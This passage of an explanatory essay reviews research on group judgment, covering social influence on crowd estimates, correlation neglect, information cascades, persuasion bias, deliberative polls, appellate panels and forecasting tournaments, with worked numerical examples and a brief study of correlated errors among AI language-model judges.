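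A student may be right to become more confident after seeing the average of twelve guesses, since that average is usually better than her own guess. But the agreement that follows isn't further evidence, because the twelve people moved toward the same number after seeing the same average. An outsider who sees only their final answers can't tell whether they reached them independently.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) found that social influence can make a group's average estimate more accurate, which challenged the idea that it brings no improvement. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, they put 1,360 people into online groups of 40 and gave them estimation tasks. In decentralized groups, each person saw the average answer of a few neighbors, and everyone had the same number of neighbors. In centralized groups, one person influenced everybody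 else. The average estimate became reliably more accurate in the decentralized groups, even as people's answers became more alike. In the centralized groups, the average moved toward the central person's estimate, which often made it less accurate.

Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement to people whose first answers were more accurate. They tended to revise less than the others, so the group's average moved toward their answers. Suppose the truth is 60 and three people guess 60, 30 and 30, an average of 40. If the person who guessed 60 doesn't revise, and the others each move halfway toward the average of the other two guesses, they both move to 37.5 and the group's average rises to 45.

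| Who revises | New estimates | New average |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 45, 37.5, 37.5 | 40 |
| Only the two who are far off | 60, 37.5, 37.5 | 45 |
| Only the person who is right | 45, 30, 30 | 35 |

Influence improves the group's estimate in the second case and harms it in the third, depending on whether the people who hold firm are the ones who know. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* applies the same idea, using differences in how far people resist influence to get a better collective estimate. But people may also hold firm because of pride, rank or ideology, and then others can't infer from their resistance whether they are right. Confidence is also an unreliable guide. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites evidence that people can change their predictions for the worse after learning how confident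 others are.

Whether social influence makes a group more accurate also depends on the distribution of first guesses. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* found that guesses on 32 factual questions typically included a few extremely high ones. These strongly affect the average, so a group can improve it just by getting the few people who made them to guess lower. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* reanalyzed four earlier datasets, covering 2,885 people, and concluded that a network that helps with one distribution of first estimates can do harm with another. So a group can't count on a decentralized network to make it more accurate, and a centralized one isn't always harmful.

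### Accurate groups of political allies

*The wisdom of partisan crowds*, by Becker, Ethan Porter and Centola (2019), is the experiment that counts most directly against worries about like-minded groups. They chose factual questions that Republicans and Democrats each tend to answer in the direction that suits their party. Participants answered online, saw the average answer of several others from their own party, and could then revise. If like-minded groups always amplified their members' bias, each party's answers should have moved further from the truth.

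Instead, both parties became more accurate. The gap between them also narrowed, although neither saw the other's answers. By contrast, discussing race had driven Myers and Bishop's student groups further apart. Sharing a political side is evidently not enough to make a group less accurate.

The partisans exchanged numbers, while Myers and Bishop's students exchanged arguments and could see who was making them. Someone who revises an estimate of a statistic after seeing an anonymous average has no reputation to protect and hears no new one-sided arguments. The questions also had true answers, and people who knew more about them could keep the average from drifting. On a question of value, it is much less clear that the people who refuse to move know something the others don't. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that partisans can correct each other on facts, but it provides little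 evidence about whether like-minded people debating values would do the same.

### Starting with real disagreement

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues designed the pilot task to find out whether disagreement before a discussion would help a group solve it. They asked each student which candidate they preferred and used the answers to assemble groups of three. In some groups, all three members preferred the same wrong candidate. In others, the members disagreed but all preferred wrong ones. In a third set, one member preferred the right candidate, C, but knew no more than the others.

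| Before discussion | Groups | Chose C |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, and nobody preferred C | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one member preferred C | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, while unanimous groups talked for 15. They mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 54%, and their members learned more from each other. The members of one unanimous group mentioned no facts. They said whom they preferred, found that they agreed, and chose that candidate. Four unanimous groups mentioned no facts about candidate C.

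The most surprising result, and the least secure, is that groups whose members all started out wrong did better when they preferred different wrong candidates. Having to defend A against B led them to examine the candidates more thoroughly, and some discovered C. Of the 46 groups that disagreed in this way, 12 chose the right pilot, compared with 2 of the 28 that agreed, so nearly three-quarters of the groups that disagreed still chose wrongly. The difference is barely statistically significant, and the researchers could not assign people to groups entirely at random.

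Earlier experiments had given mixed results. Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement by giving members different facts, and their divided groups did no better than the others (12% against 24%). Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that at most 15 of 57 groups actually had the intended disagreement. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001), in *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, had groups of three choose among three candidates. None of the groups that were unanimous at the start chose the best candidate, compared with 5% of those with a lone dissenter and half of those in which all three members disagreed. However, if all three members preferred different candidates, one of them must have supported the best one from the start.

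The evidence is therefore stronger for including someone who favors the right answer than for disagreement itself. But a group that doesn't know the right answer can't pick that person in advance. It can only include people with different views, which improves the chance that one of them is right.

### Appointing a devil's advocate

A group without a dissenter can assign a member to argue against the prevailing view, a remedy that Janis also recommended. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared such role-players with a person who really disagreed, measuring the number and quality of the solutions people produced. There were three kinds of devil's advocate: one who participants knew privately agreed with the assigned position, one who they knew privately disagreed with it, and one whose private view they didn't know. The authentic dissenter led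 to better results than all three.

The first comparison is the most revealing because that advocate believed what she was arguing, and sincerity alone evidently wasn't enough. Perhaps people take an argument less seriously when they know the speaker was told to make it, since they can't tell whether she would have risked making it otherwise. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people who heard a devil's advocate mainly thought of further support for their original view.

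Appointed devil's advocates can still help. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate chose better than groups that discussed freely, but they also had more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The benefit might be smaller when the members' own facts point more strongly to the wrong option. Nemeth and colleagues compared an appointed critic with a real one, while *Uncovering hidden profiles* compared an appointed critic with no critic, so an appointed critic may well be better than none but worse than someone who sincerely disagrees.

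In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) tested the effects of real disagreement and of an assigned devil's advocate. Groups of three repeatedly divided money between two options, and the researchers measured how far they persisted with a losing one. Persistence fell in groups that had both a devil's advocate and members who began with different preferences. In that experiment, the devil's advocate helped people who already disagreed to make use of their disagreement, but did not substitute for it.

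### When nobody disagrees

Several remedies work only if someone in the group already has doubts. An ally, as in Asch's experiments, makes it easier for a person who sees that the majority is wrong to say so, and a secret ballot reveals a member's hidden objection. Neither helps if all the members sincerely agree. The gains that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured also require members who actually prefer different options.

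Other measures could help a unanimous group, though the evidence for them is thinner. Collecting estimates before members see each other's answers preserves any differences between them, but it doesn't reduce correlated error. Tom Postmes and colleagues found in 2001 that a norm of critical discussion improved decisions in hidden profiles. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspect that the norm may work partly by bringing out existing disagreement, and they leave open whether it would help a group that has none. Business Standard's *Book Extract*, on contrarian teams, recommends giving roles to experts with different knowledge instead of appointing artificial dissenters. That can work even if the experts agree at first, as long as each knows something the others don't.

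Warning members that they may be missing something is not enough to correct a group's shared mistake. Before the discussion, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told every group that each member held facts the others lacked, that one candidate was clearly the best, and that their task was to find that candidate. Of the 28 groups that began by agreeing on a wrong candidate, 26 still chose wrongly.

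## Models of when a shared shift is justified and when it is an error

People who reason correctly can end a discussion with more extreme views than any of them held at the start. Whether this shift is justified depends on where their opinions came from, as a simple calculation shows.

### Three opinions from one source or from three

Three people want to know whether a new medicine works, and each starts out thinking it 50% likely that it does. Each then gets a signal, such as the result of a small trial, that is right 70% of the time. All three signals favor the medicine. Before they talk, each should think it 70% likely to work, which is odds of 7 to 3.

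Suppose the signals come from separate trials and are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another no more likely. When the three people pool their signals, the odds multiply:

(7/3)³ = 343/27 ≈ 12.7 to 1,

or about 93%. Everyone has moved from 70% to 93%, so the group has polarized, and it was right to. (If one signal had gone the other way, it would have canceled one of the favorable signals and left the group at 70%.)

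Now suppose that all three read about the same trial. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai, 2021) points out that when people's information is perfectly correlated, there is effectively only one opinion in the group. The members should therefore stay at 70% confidence. If they treat each other's opinions as independent, they will multiply the odds and reach 93%. Over many such questions, they would expect to be wrong about 7% of the time but would actually be wrong 30% of the time.

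| Where the three opinions come from | Justified belief | Belief if members assume independence |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate trials | 93% | 93% |
| Two trials, one of which two members read | 84% | 93% |
| One trial that all three read | 70% | 93% |

Questionnaires given before and after the discussion would show the same shift in all three rows. The colleagues who became surer of a proposal by pooling different arguments may belong in the top row, but only if they didn't all get those arguments from the same book.

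Economists call the mistake in the lower rows correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes it as mistaking agreement between sources for independent corroboration. According to *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017), Enke and Zimmermann found it common even in simple experiments where the overlap between sources was mechanical. The same paper mentions an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which people came closer to reasoning correctly when they could all see everyone who had gone before them. People seem more likely to neglect correlation when they don't know who has been listening to whom, or when the pattern is too complicated to work out.

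A group that reasons correctly may even overrule advice that all its members gave. Suppose the three people are doctors who prescribe a medicine only when they are at least 90% sure it works. At 70%, each recommends waiting. But if their evidence is independent, the group should be 93% sure and should prescribe it. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) credits the general point to Sobel, who observed in 2014 that a group combining its members' recommendations correctly is unlikely to stay between the lowest and the highest of them. The same paper shows that a more cautious group, one that allows for the worst case of how its members' information might overlap, can always stay within that range. Moderation is therefore sensible only for people who can't trace where their opinions came from.

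### The effective number of independent judges

Most groups fall somewhere between one source and entirely separate ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. To find that number, as *Why Are Experts Correlated?* explains, they asked how many independent experts would leave a decision-maker with the same uncertainty. If *n* people's errors have an average correlation of *r*, the answer is

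*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

It comes from setting the variance of the group's average error, given earlier, equal to σ²/*m*, which is the variance for *m* independent people, and solving for *m*. With *r* = 0.3, 100 people are equivalent to 100/30.7, or about 3.3, independent people.

| People | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
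| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, however large the group is. Reducing the correlation from 0.3 to 0.1 nearly triples the effective number for the original 100.

The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate, that their errors average zero in the long run, that the group weights everyone equally, and that every pair has the same correlation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) calls the last assumption "exchangeable errors", and it often fails because real groups contain cliques. In the middle row of the medicine table, the three pairs have correlations of 1, 0 and 0. The formula uses their average, one-third, and gives 1.8 judges. Someone who knew which two members had read the same trial could count that trial once and get the full value of two judges.

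*r* describes people's errors, not their opinions. Competent people often agree because they are often right, and that agreement doesn't make the group less accurate. To measure *r*, a researcher needs questions with known answers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine AI language models from seven developers, which judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On 1,000 questions, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Using a rougher method, Kohli estimated that ten people answering questions of this kind were equivalent to between 4 and 5.8 independent judges. People's errors can evidently be correlated even if they never meet,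 since some questions mislead almost everyone.

Agreement among correlated advisers is still evidence, but it is weaker than agreement among independent ones. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they were independent, all fourteen would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.5 in the hidden quantities that determine whether each adviser is right, they are all wrong about once in 66. They are unanimous on roughly 37% of the questions, so about 4% of their unanimous verdicts are wrong. That is far below one adviser's 30% error rate, but a listener who assumed independence would put the chance that a unanimous verdict is wrong at about 1 in 140,000.

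### Information cascades

Opinions that start out independent can become less so as people watch each other. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this happens among people who all reason correctly. In its model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each person has a private signal and sees earlier people's decisions, but not their signals.

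Suppose again that each signal is right 70% of the time. Ann goes first and adopts, so Bob infers that her signal was favorable. If Bob's signal is favorable too, he adopts. If it is unfavorable, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin. When Carol sees that both have adopted, she knows Ann's signal was favorable and Bob's probably was, so adopting is about 75% likely to be right. An unfavorable signal of her own would lower that to 57%, so she adopts whatever her signal is. The next person therefore learns nothing new from her decision. He faces the same choice she did and adopts as well, and so does everyone after him.

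After a hundred people have adopted, the chance that they are right is still only 75%. By the model's formula, about a quarter of cascades with signals of this quality settle on the wrong choice, even though pooling the hundred private signals would almost certainly identify the right one. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites research on patients who turned down good donor kidneys because earlier patients on the waiting list had refused them.

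Nobody in the model is overconfident, because Carol's successors know how little evidence they are following. Someone who reads every adoption as a separate signal is double counting, and after ten adoptions would put the odds at about 4,800 to 1, when the correct odds are about 3 to 1. The difference matters most when contrary evidence arrives. If everyone learns of one unfavorable signal as strong as the others, the correct odds fall to about 1.3 to 1, the next person's own signal again decides their choice, and the cascade can end. Someone who believes the odds are 4,800 to 1 will remain almost certain after the same signal. So a cascade among careful reasoners is fragile, but double counting can make it very hard to reverse.

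A committee that goes around the table asking for verdicts invites a cascade. If members give their reasons as well, they reveal their signals. More rounds of watching each other's decisions won't do the same job. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) proves that an arbitrarily large group of perfect reasoners who see only each other's actions learns no faster in the long run than a small group whose members see each other's signals. (The title borrows Janis's word, but these reasoners have no wish for agreement. They ignore their own signals for long periods because the others' behavior seems to be better evidence.)

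### Hearing the same opinion more than once

People who talk repeatedly can also count evidence twice by treating repeated information as new. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) model this error, which they call persuasion bias, in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*.

The medicine example shows how much damage this can do even when the first shift was justified. On Monday, three people with independent signals pool them and correctly move to 93%. On Tuesday they meet again, and each hears two colleagues say 93%. If each takes those statements as new evidence, the odds rise from 12.7 to 1 to about 2,050 to 1, or 99.95%, even though no one has learned anything since Monday. *Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions* (2016) finds the same result in a more general model, where repeated interaction makes the group overconfident and its beliefs more extreme, and identifies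 this effect with group polarization.

DeMarzo and colleagues found that persuasion bias also makes a person's influence depend on her connections as well as her accuracy. Suppose a coordinator has ten colleagues who talk to her but never to each other, and each person repeatedly replaces her estimate with the average of her own and those she hears. After one round, every colleague's estimate partly reflects the coordinator's, but she treats it as entirely theirs when she averages again. If they continue until they agree, her starting estimate gets 11/31 of the weight, or about 35%, instead of the 1/11 it would get in an equal average. If she starts at 80% and the others at 50%, the group settles at about 61%, while an equal average would be about 53%.

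Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012) tested this bias experimentally in *Influential listeners* and found that influence depended on listening to many people as well as on being heard by many. They treat pure persuasion bias as the extreme case of a more general rule, so the coordinator's exact share is not a reliable prediction for a real office.

DeMarzo and colleagues also showed that, in their model of persuasion bias, people's opinions on separate issues line up along a single spectrum, so knowing where someone stands on one issue tells you where they stand on the rest. The pattern of who talks to whom could produce a consistent set of views that an outsider might take for a worked-out philosophy.

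### Stopping the search too early

Even a community that counts every piece of evidence exactly once can go wrong if its beliefs determine what evidence it collects. The philosopher Kevin Zollman made this argument in papers from 2007 and 2010. In his best-known model, scientists choose between a familiar treatment and a new one that is slightly better. They learn about the new treatment only by using it, and they share their results with their contacts. If everyone sees everyone's results, an unlucky run of early failures can persuade the whole community to give up on the new treatment, and then nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. If each scientist hears from only a few others, some are likely to keep trying it for longer, so the community takes more time to agree but is more often right when it does.

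Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor objected in 2017 that this result depends on the model's parameters. It appears when learning is hard, as when the community is small, each scientist gathers little data, or the treatments are almost equally good. Otherwise dense communication does little harm and saves time. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), which calls the harm from dense connections the Zollman effect, gives the objection some support. Most of the networks it simulated never reached a wrong consensus, which it attributes to the networks' size. The networks that did badly had too few connections. They contained small isolated clusters whose members happened to favor the familiar option at the start, never tested the other one, and had no contact with anyone who did.

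The Zollman effect is therefore worth checking for, but it is a poor basis for a general rule that communities should talk less. An isolated group that starts with a shared belief and tests nothing else has a simpler problem, which is that it gets no evidence about the alternatives, however densely its members are connected.

Discussion can also end before the useful evidence comes out. Bauer and Haret (2026), in *You All Need to Hear This*, analyze groups in which only dissenters disclose evidence, because people who agree with the majority see nothing to correct. Suppose there are 100 pieces of evidence, 60 for option A and 40 for option B, and each member of a large group starts with a random 39. Most members favor A, which is correct. The dissenters then reveal their evidence for B, which together almost certainly covers all 40 pieces. Nobody can hold more than 39 pieces for A, so everyone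 switches to B. With no dissenters left, the discussion stops and much of the evidence for A stays private. The group is now unanimously wrong, although most members started out right and nobody lied or counted any evidence twice. When members start with somewhat more than 40 pieces each, a few keep supporting A, reveal the rest of the evidence and win the others back. Bauer and Haret acknowledge that their model leaves out strategic behavior and people's ability to reject evidence they hear.

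### Questions that may have no correct answer

All these models assume that one answer is correct, since a signal can be right 70% of the time only if there is a right answer. Bauer and Haret define the better option as the one with more evidence behind it. Kohli, who scored the language models against the majority view of 100 people, concedes that on contested items this view may only reflect what most people prefer. Moral questions may have no correct answer of the kind the models need. Even if they do, nobody has a list of correct answers with which to measure how often people are right or how closely their errors are correlated, so any effective number for a panel of moral judges would be a guess.

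The models still apply to the factual beliefs on which moral views rest. Three people who oppose a policy because they think it will cause a famine may rely on one shared forecast or three separate ones, and the calculation for the medicine applies here unchanged. We can also count arguments without deciding whether their conclusion is true. If three people accept a principle because they read the same philosopher, they have one person's reasons for it, even if each sincerely holds it.

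All three people count when the aim is to learn how many people want something, since each of them does want it. But their agreement adds little evidence, beyond what the philosopher wrote, that it is worth wanting.

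## Field studies of citizens, judges and forecasters deliberating

Sunstein found the laboratory results so regular that he called them a law and applied it to juries, legislatures, political parties and university faculties. He wrote in 1999 that group polarization is "the conventional consequence of group deliberation." *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* adds that "we may confidently predict" that people moderately critical of a war will sharply oppose it after discussing it. If he is right, the additional political deliberation that some theorists recommend will make citizens' views more extreme.

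The law of group polarization can be read broadly, as a claim that any group whose average leans one way will move further that way, or narrowly, as a claim about like-minded groups only. Random samples of citizens can test the broad reading, because most groups lean at least slightly to one side, but testing the narrow reading requires groups of people who already agree.

### Two cities in Colorado

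*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports a 2005 experiment with 63 citizens from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The researchers turned away people who didn't fit their city's reputation, such as Boulder residents who liked Vice President Dick Cheney. Participants met in small groups drawn from a single city to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They gave their opinions anonymously before and after trying to reach a group decision on each issue.

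The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative, so the two cities moved further apart. Opinions within each group also became more alike, even in the anonymous answers. Myers and Bishop had found a similar widening gap among high-school students discussing race. The Colorado experiment found the same pattern among adults, on issues that were then dividing the country.

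The experiment had only about ten groups. All of them were like-minded and talked without a moderator or balanced briefing material, so the result could depend on the members' agreement, the lack of structure, or both. Sunstein (2009) later used the study to introduce a much larger argument, that enclaves of like-minded people are often a breeding ground for extreme movements, including terrorist networks. A short conversation among strangers is weak support for that. He also points out that such movements isolate their members and discredit what outsiders tell them, and neither happened in the Colorado experiment.

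*Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000), a larger jury study, reports on more than 500 mock juries made up of over 3,000 citizens eligible for jury service. When jurors rated how severely to punish a company, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones, as the law of group polarization predicts. When they set a sum of money, however, the jury's figure was systematically higher than its median member had wanted. Even juries that started with low figures moved up, which the law does not predict.

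The researchers' explanation is a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which a juror who wants to send a company a powerful message has an easier case to make than one who wants to go easy on it. Most of the University of Chicago law students in a follow-up experiment agreed that higher awards were easier to argue for. So the direction a group moves can depend on which side has better arguments available in the surrounding culture, regardless of how the members leaned at the start.

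### Judges on three-member panels

Federal appeals courts in the United States usually decide cases in panels of three judges, and they assign judges to panels at random, so judges can't seek out colleagues who agree with them. In *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (2004), Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman used the appointing president's party as a rough measure of each judge's ideology. They asked whether judges voted along party lines, and whether they did so more when sitting with two colleagues from the same party and less with two from the other party.

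All three patterns appeared in several areas of law, including campaign finance and environmental regulation. None appeared in criminal appeals or in disputes over the government's taking of private property. In abortion and capital punishment cases, judges voted along party lines regardless of who sat with them. This fits Sunstein's observation that people are least likely to change views they have thought about a lot.

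The researchers had to examine individual votes because the outcomes of cases would depend on a panel's makeup even if judges ignored each other. Suppose Democratic appointees side with the plaintiff 60% of the time, Republican appointees do so 40% of the time, and each judge votes independently. The plaintiff would then win 65% of cases before three Democratic appointees, 55% before two, 45% before one and 35% before none. *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions* (Cohen, 2025) examined about 640,000 decisions from 1985 to 2020 and found that a panel's political makeup was associated with outcomes in categories covering about 90% of all cases. This shows that ideology matters widely in these courts, but the association alone doesn't show that like-minded judges make each other more extreme, because it could arise even if judges voted independently.

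A judge votes more ideologically on a uniform panel than on a mixed one, but we don't know which panel moves her away from how she would vote alone, because these judges don't record a vote before they confer and rarely decide appeals alone. She may become more extreme among allies. Or she may vote on a uniform panel as she would alone, and moderate only when a colleague from the other party tells her something she didn't know. A lone dissenter on a mixed panel may also go along with the majority to avoid the effort and conflict of writing a dissent. The experiment with judges is therefore good evidence that opposition moderates people, but weaker evidence that like-minded company makes them more extreme.

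### Thousands of discussions in deliberative polls

Fishkin's deliberative polls directly test the broad reading. Organizers recruit a random sample of citizens and randomly divide them into small groups. Participants receive balanced briefing material, talk with a moderator present, and question panels of experts who disagree. They answer a confidential questionnaire before and after, and nobody asks them to reach a joint decision.

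Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, analyzed 21 of these polls, with 372 groups and 5,736 participants. Each group discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. The researchers put opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the neutral point, and measured polarization as

(average after − average before) × *S*,

where *S* is +1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below. A group that moves from 0.6 to 0.65 scores +0.05, and so does one that moves from 0.4 to 0.35. A negative score means movement back toward the middle or past it. They measured the loss of variety as the fall in the standard deviation of members' opinions. They also checked whether groups moved toward the starting views of their socially advantaged members.

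| Change after discussion | Share of cases showing it | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the nearer extreme | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Toward less varied opinions | 59.5% | +0.013 |
| Toward the views of the men | 46.4% | +0.008 |
| Toward the views of the better educated | 44.7% | −0.013 |
| Toward the views of those with higher incomes | 48.5% | 0.000 |

More groups moderated than polarized, and the average shift was 2.2% of the scale away from the extreme the group already favored. In the older laboratory studies, shifts ran from 2.3% to 12.5% toward that extreme. People in the polls did change their opinions, by about a fifth of the scale on average counting moves in either direction, but not consistently toward their group's extreme.

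Some of the slight moderation may be a statistical artifact. A small group whose average is high on one questionnaire, partly by luck, will tend to score nearer the middle on the next. The loss of variety may also have causes other than discussion. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) compares participants in two large online deliberative polls, covering 32 countries, with people who only answered the surveys. Opinions consistently converged among people who had no discussion, while among those who deliberated they converged on some issues and diverged on others. On more than nine in ten questions, discussion changed the ranking of participants from most opposed to most in favor more than answering a survey twice did.

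Luskin and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing two processes in any discussion. People seek approval and avoid disagreement, which should make them more alike and more extreme. They also weigh the merits, which should bring them closer to their "full-consideration" attitudes, the ones they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. This idea closely resembles the idealized wishes in CEV. Before people deliberate, partisan media and like-minded friends may have made their opinions more extreme than their full-consideration attitudes, while inattention may have kept them more moderate. If these two influences are about equally strong, good deliberation should polarize opinions about half the time and moderate them the other half.

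This is plausible, but nobody can observe a full-consideration attitude, so the polls cannot show that people moved toward theirs. Luskin and colleagues also propose treating strong, routine polarization as a sign that a discussion wasn't very deliberative. If critics accept that test, the claim that deliberation doesn't polarize becomes partly true by definition. Critics can avoid this problem by asking about features that organizers control, such as whether there was a moderator.

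The results count heavily against the broad reading. Mixed membership alone can't explain why the groups in these polls did not polarize, because Moscovici and Zavalloni's schoolboys had not been sorted by opinion either, and their groups did. But randomly assigned groups usually contain people on both sides, so the polls provide little evidence about like-minded groups such as those in Colorado.

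The same limit applies to the best-known American poll. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a long weekend in Dallas in 2019 at which 526 registered voters discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups averaging about 13 people. Another 844 voters answered the questionnaires but did not attend. Of the 47 policy proposals, 26 divided the parties sharply. On these, at least 15% of each party took the most extreme position, at opposite ends of the scale, and most of the rest who had an opinion leaned toward their own party's end.

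The voters who attended changed their opinions substantially, which narrowed the divide between the parties, and they came to dislike the other party much less. Fishkin and colleagues call this depolarization, by which they mainly mean a smaller gap between the parties. They also count a proposal as depolarized if both parties end up on the same side of it, even if the gap hasn't shrunk. The poll shows that Republicans and Democrats can moderate when they meet under good conditions, but not how Republicans would change if they deliberated only with each other.

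### Like-minded groups with rules

John Dryzek and colleagues went further in *Science* in 2019, writing that deliberation can overcome polarization "even in groups of like-minded partisans" and that groups become more extreme only when deliberative conditions are missing. On this view, how a discussion is structured matters more than who takes part, and the Colorado groups became more extreme because their discussions lacked that structure.

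Two Finnish experiments provide the most relevant evidence. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä (2015) surveyed people's attitudes to immigration and separated those who welcomed it from those who wanted to restrict it. They then assigned them at random to like-minded or mixed groups. Every group had a moderator, rules for respectful discussion and background information. Contrary to Sunstein's law, the like-minded groups did not polarize. Opponents of immigration became more favorable to it, even when they talked only to other opponents. Marina Lindell lists the experiment among several that suggest deliberation can mitigate polarization.

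The moderation among opponents of immigration could have other explanations. The background information may have corrected exaggerated beliefs about immigrants. People may also have felt they were expected to be tolerant at a university event, much as the selfish participants in Karlsruhe may have wanted to look fair. Every group had rules, so the experiment can't show that the rules prevented polarization.

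Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019) addressed that problem by varying the rules. They grouped people who agreed about the position of the Swedish language in Finland. Some groups had a facilitator and discussion rules, while others talked freely. Opinions became more extreme in the free discussions but not in the structured ones. This experiment is the closest to a direct test of Dryzek's claim, and it supports him. However, it covered only one issue in one country, and it tested the facilitator and the rules together.

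The wider literature supports Dryzek less clearly than its reviewers suggest. *Deliberation and polarization* (2023), a systematic review, covers 80 studies, from short classroom discussions to citizens' assemblies lasting several weekends, and compares them by design. Polarization increased in 29 of the studies and decreased in 31.

| Studies with | Number | Polarization increased | Polarization decreased |
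|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups only | 11 | 64% | 27% |
| Mixed groups only | 42 | 26% | 55% |
| A facilitator | 46 | 24% | 52% |
| No facilitator | 25 | 56% | 16% |
| A random sample of the population | 22 | 27% | 50% |
| Volunteers who selected themselves | 14 | 29% | 50% |
| People recruited from particular groups | 21 | 43% | 29% |

The reviewers conclude that these patterns confirm Dryzek's argument. Yet polarization increased in seven of the eleven studies that used only like-minded groups. The tallies cover one feature at a time, so they can't show whether a facilitator would have changed that result. They also mix different outcomes. Some studies measured movement toward one extreme, others a growing gap between two camps, and others dislike of the other side.

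The design features also tend to occur together, and they vary with the researchers' field. Political scientists reported a decrease in 59% of their studies and social psychologists in only 16%. The political scientists used facilitators and briefings more often, which may explain the difference. The difference may also reflect what each field expects to find and is willing to publish. Almost 90% of the 80 studies measured the effect immediately after the discussion, so they are weak evidence about a community whose members talk for years.

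### One-sided arguments in the transcripts

Sunstein's explanation for polarization begins with the claim that a group that leans one way will hear mostly arguments for that side. In *The law of group polarization revisited* (2026), Young Jee Kim tested this by classifying the arguments in transcripts from an online deliberative poll of young American adults. The transcripts covered 453 pairings of a group with an issue. A group's makeup did not predict whether its arguments were one-sided or whether it polarized. Groups polarized in fewer than half of the pairings.

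Sunstein's explanation fails at its first step when organizers supply arguments for both sides and a group discusses them, because what members hear no longer depends on what they knew when they arrived. But organizers of deliberative polls also mix their participants, so few of Kim's groups were probably as one-sided as a group from Boulder. The link between membership and arguments might be strong in a group where everybody agrees, even if it is weak in mildly unbalanced groups.

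*Beyond Polarization* suggests that people in structured discussions can still be swayed by one-sided talk. The study linked 6,232 statements from another deliberative event, with 116 groups, to the participants' survey answers. The more support speakers expressed for a proposal, the more their group moved toward it. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views well, but no stronger when they offered new arguments. This does not fit easily with persuasive arguments theory, which gives new arguments the main role, but it does fit the finding of Brauer and colleagues that repetition can move people. The result also suggests that structure prevents polarization mainly by keeping discussion from becoming one-sided. If so, a facilitator who lets everyone in a unanimous group speak may do little good unless someone also presents the other side's case.

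### Forecasters who learn whether they were right

Forecasting tournaments can measure whether discussion makes people's judgments more accurate. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) describes one sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a leader losing office by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in online teams, and trained some of them in probability. Teams were more accurate than people working alone, and training also improved accuracy. The researchers also put the most accurate forecasters from the first year in elite teams. These teams became close-knit, with members sharing news and questioning each other's reasoning, and they were more accurate still.

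The tournament scored forecasts with the Brier score. For a question with a yes or no answer, it is

2(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.50. The rule makes unearned confidence expensive. Take the three people who read about the same medical trial and were 93% sure when they should have been 70% sure. Over many such questions, they would average about 0.53, worse than if they had always said 50%. If they had stayed at 70%, they would have averaged 0.42. A forecaster who impresses teammates with a bold prediction pays for it if the boldness has no basis.

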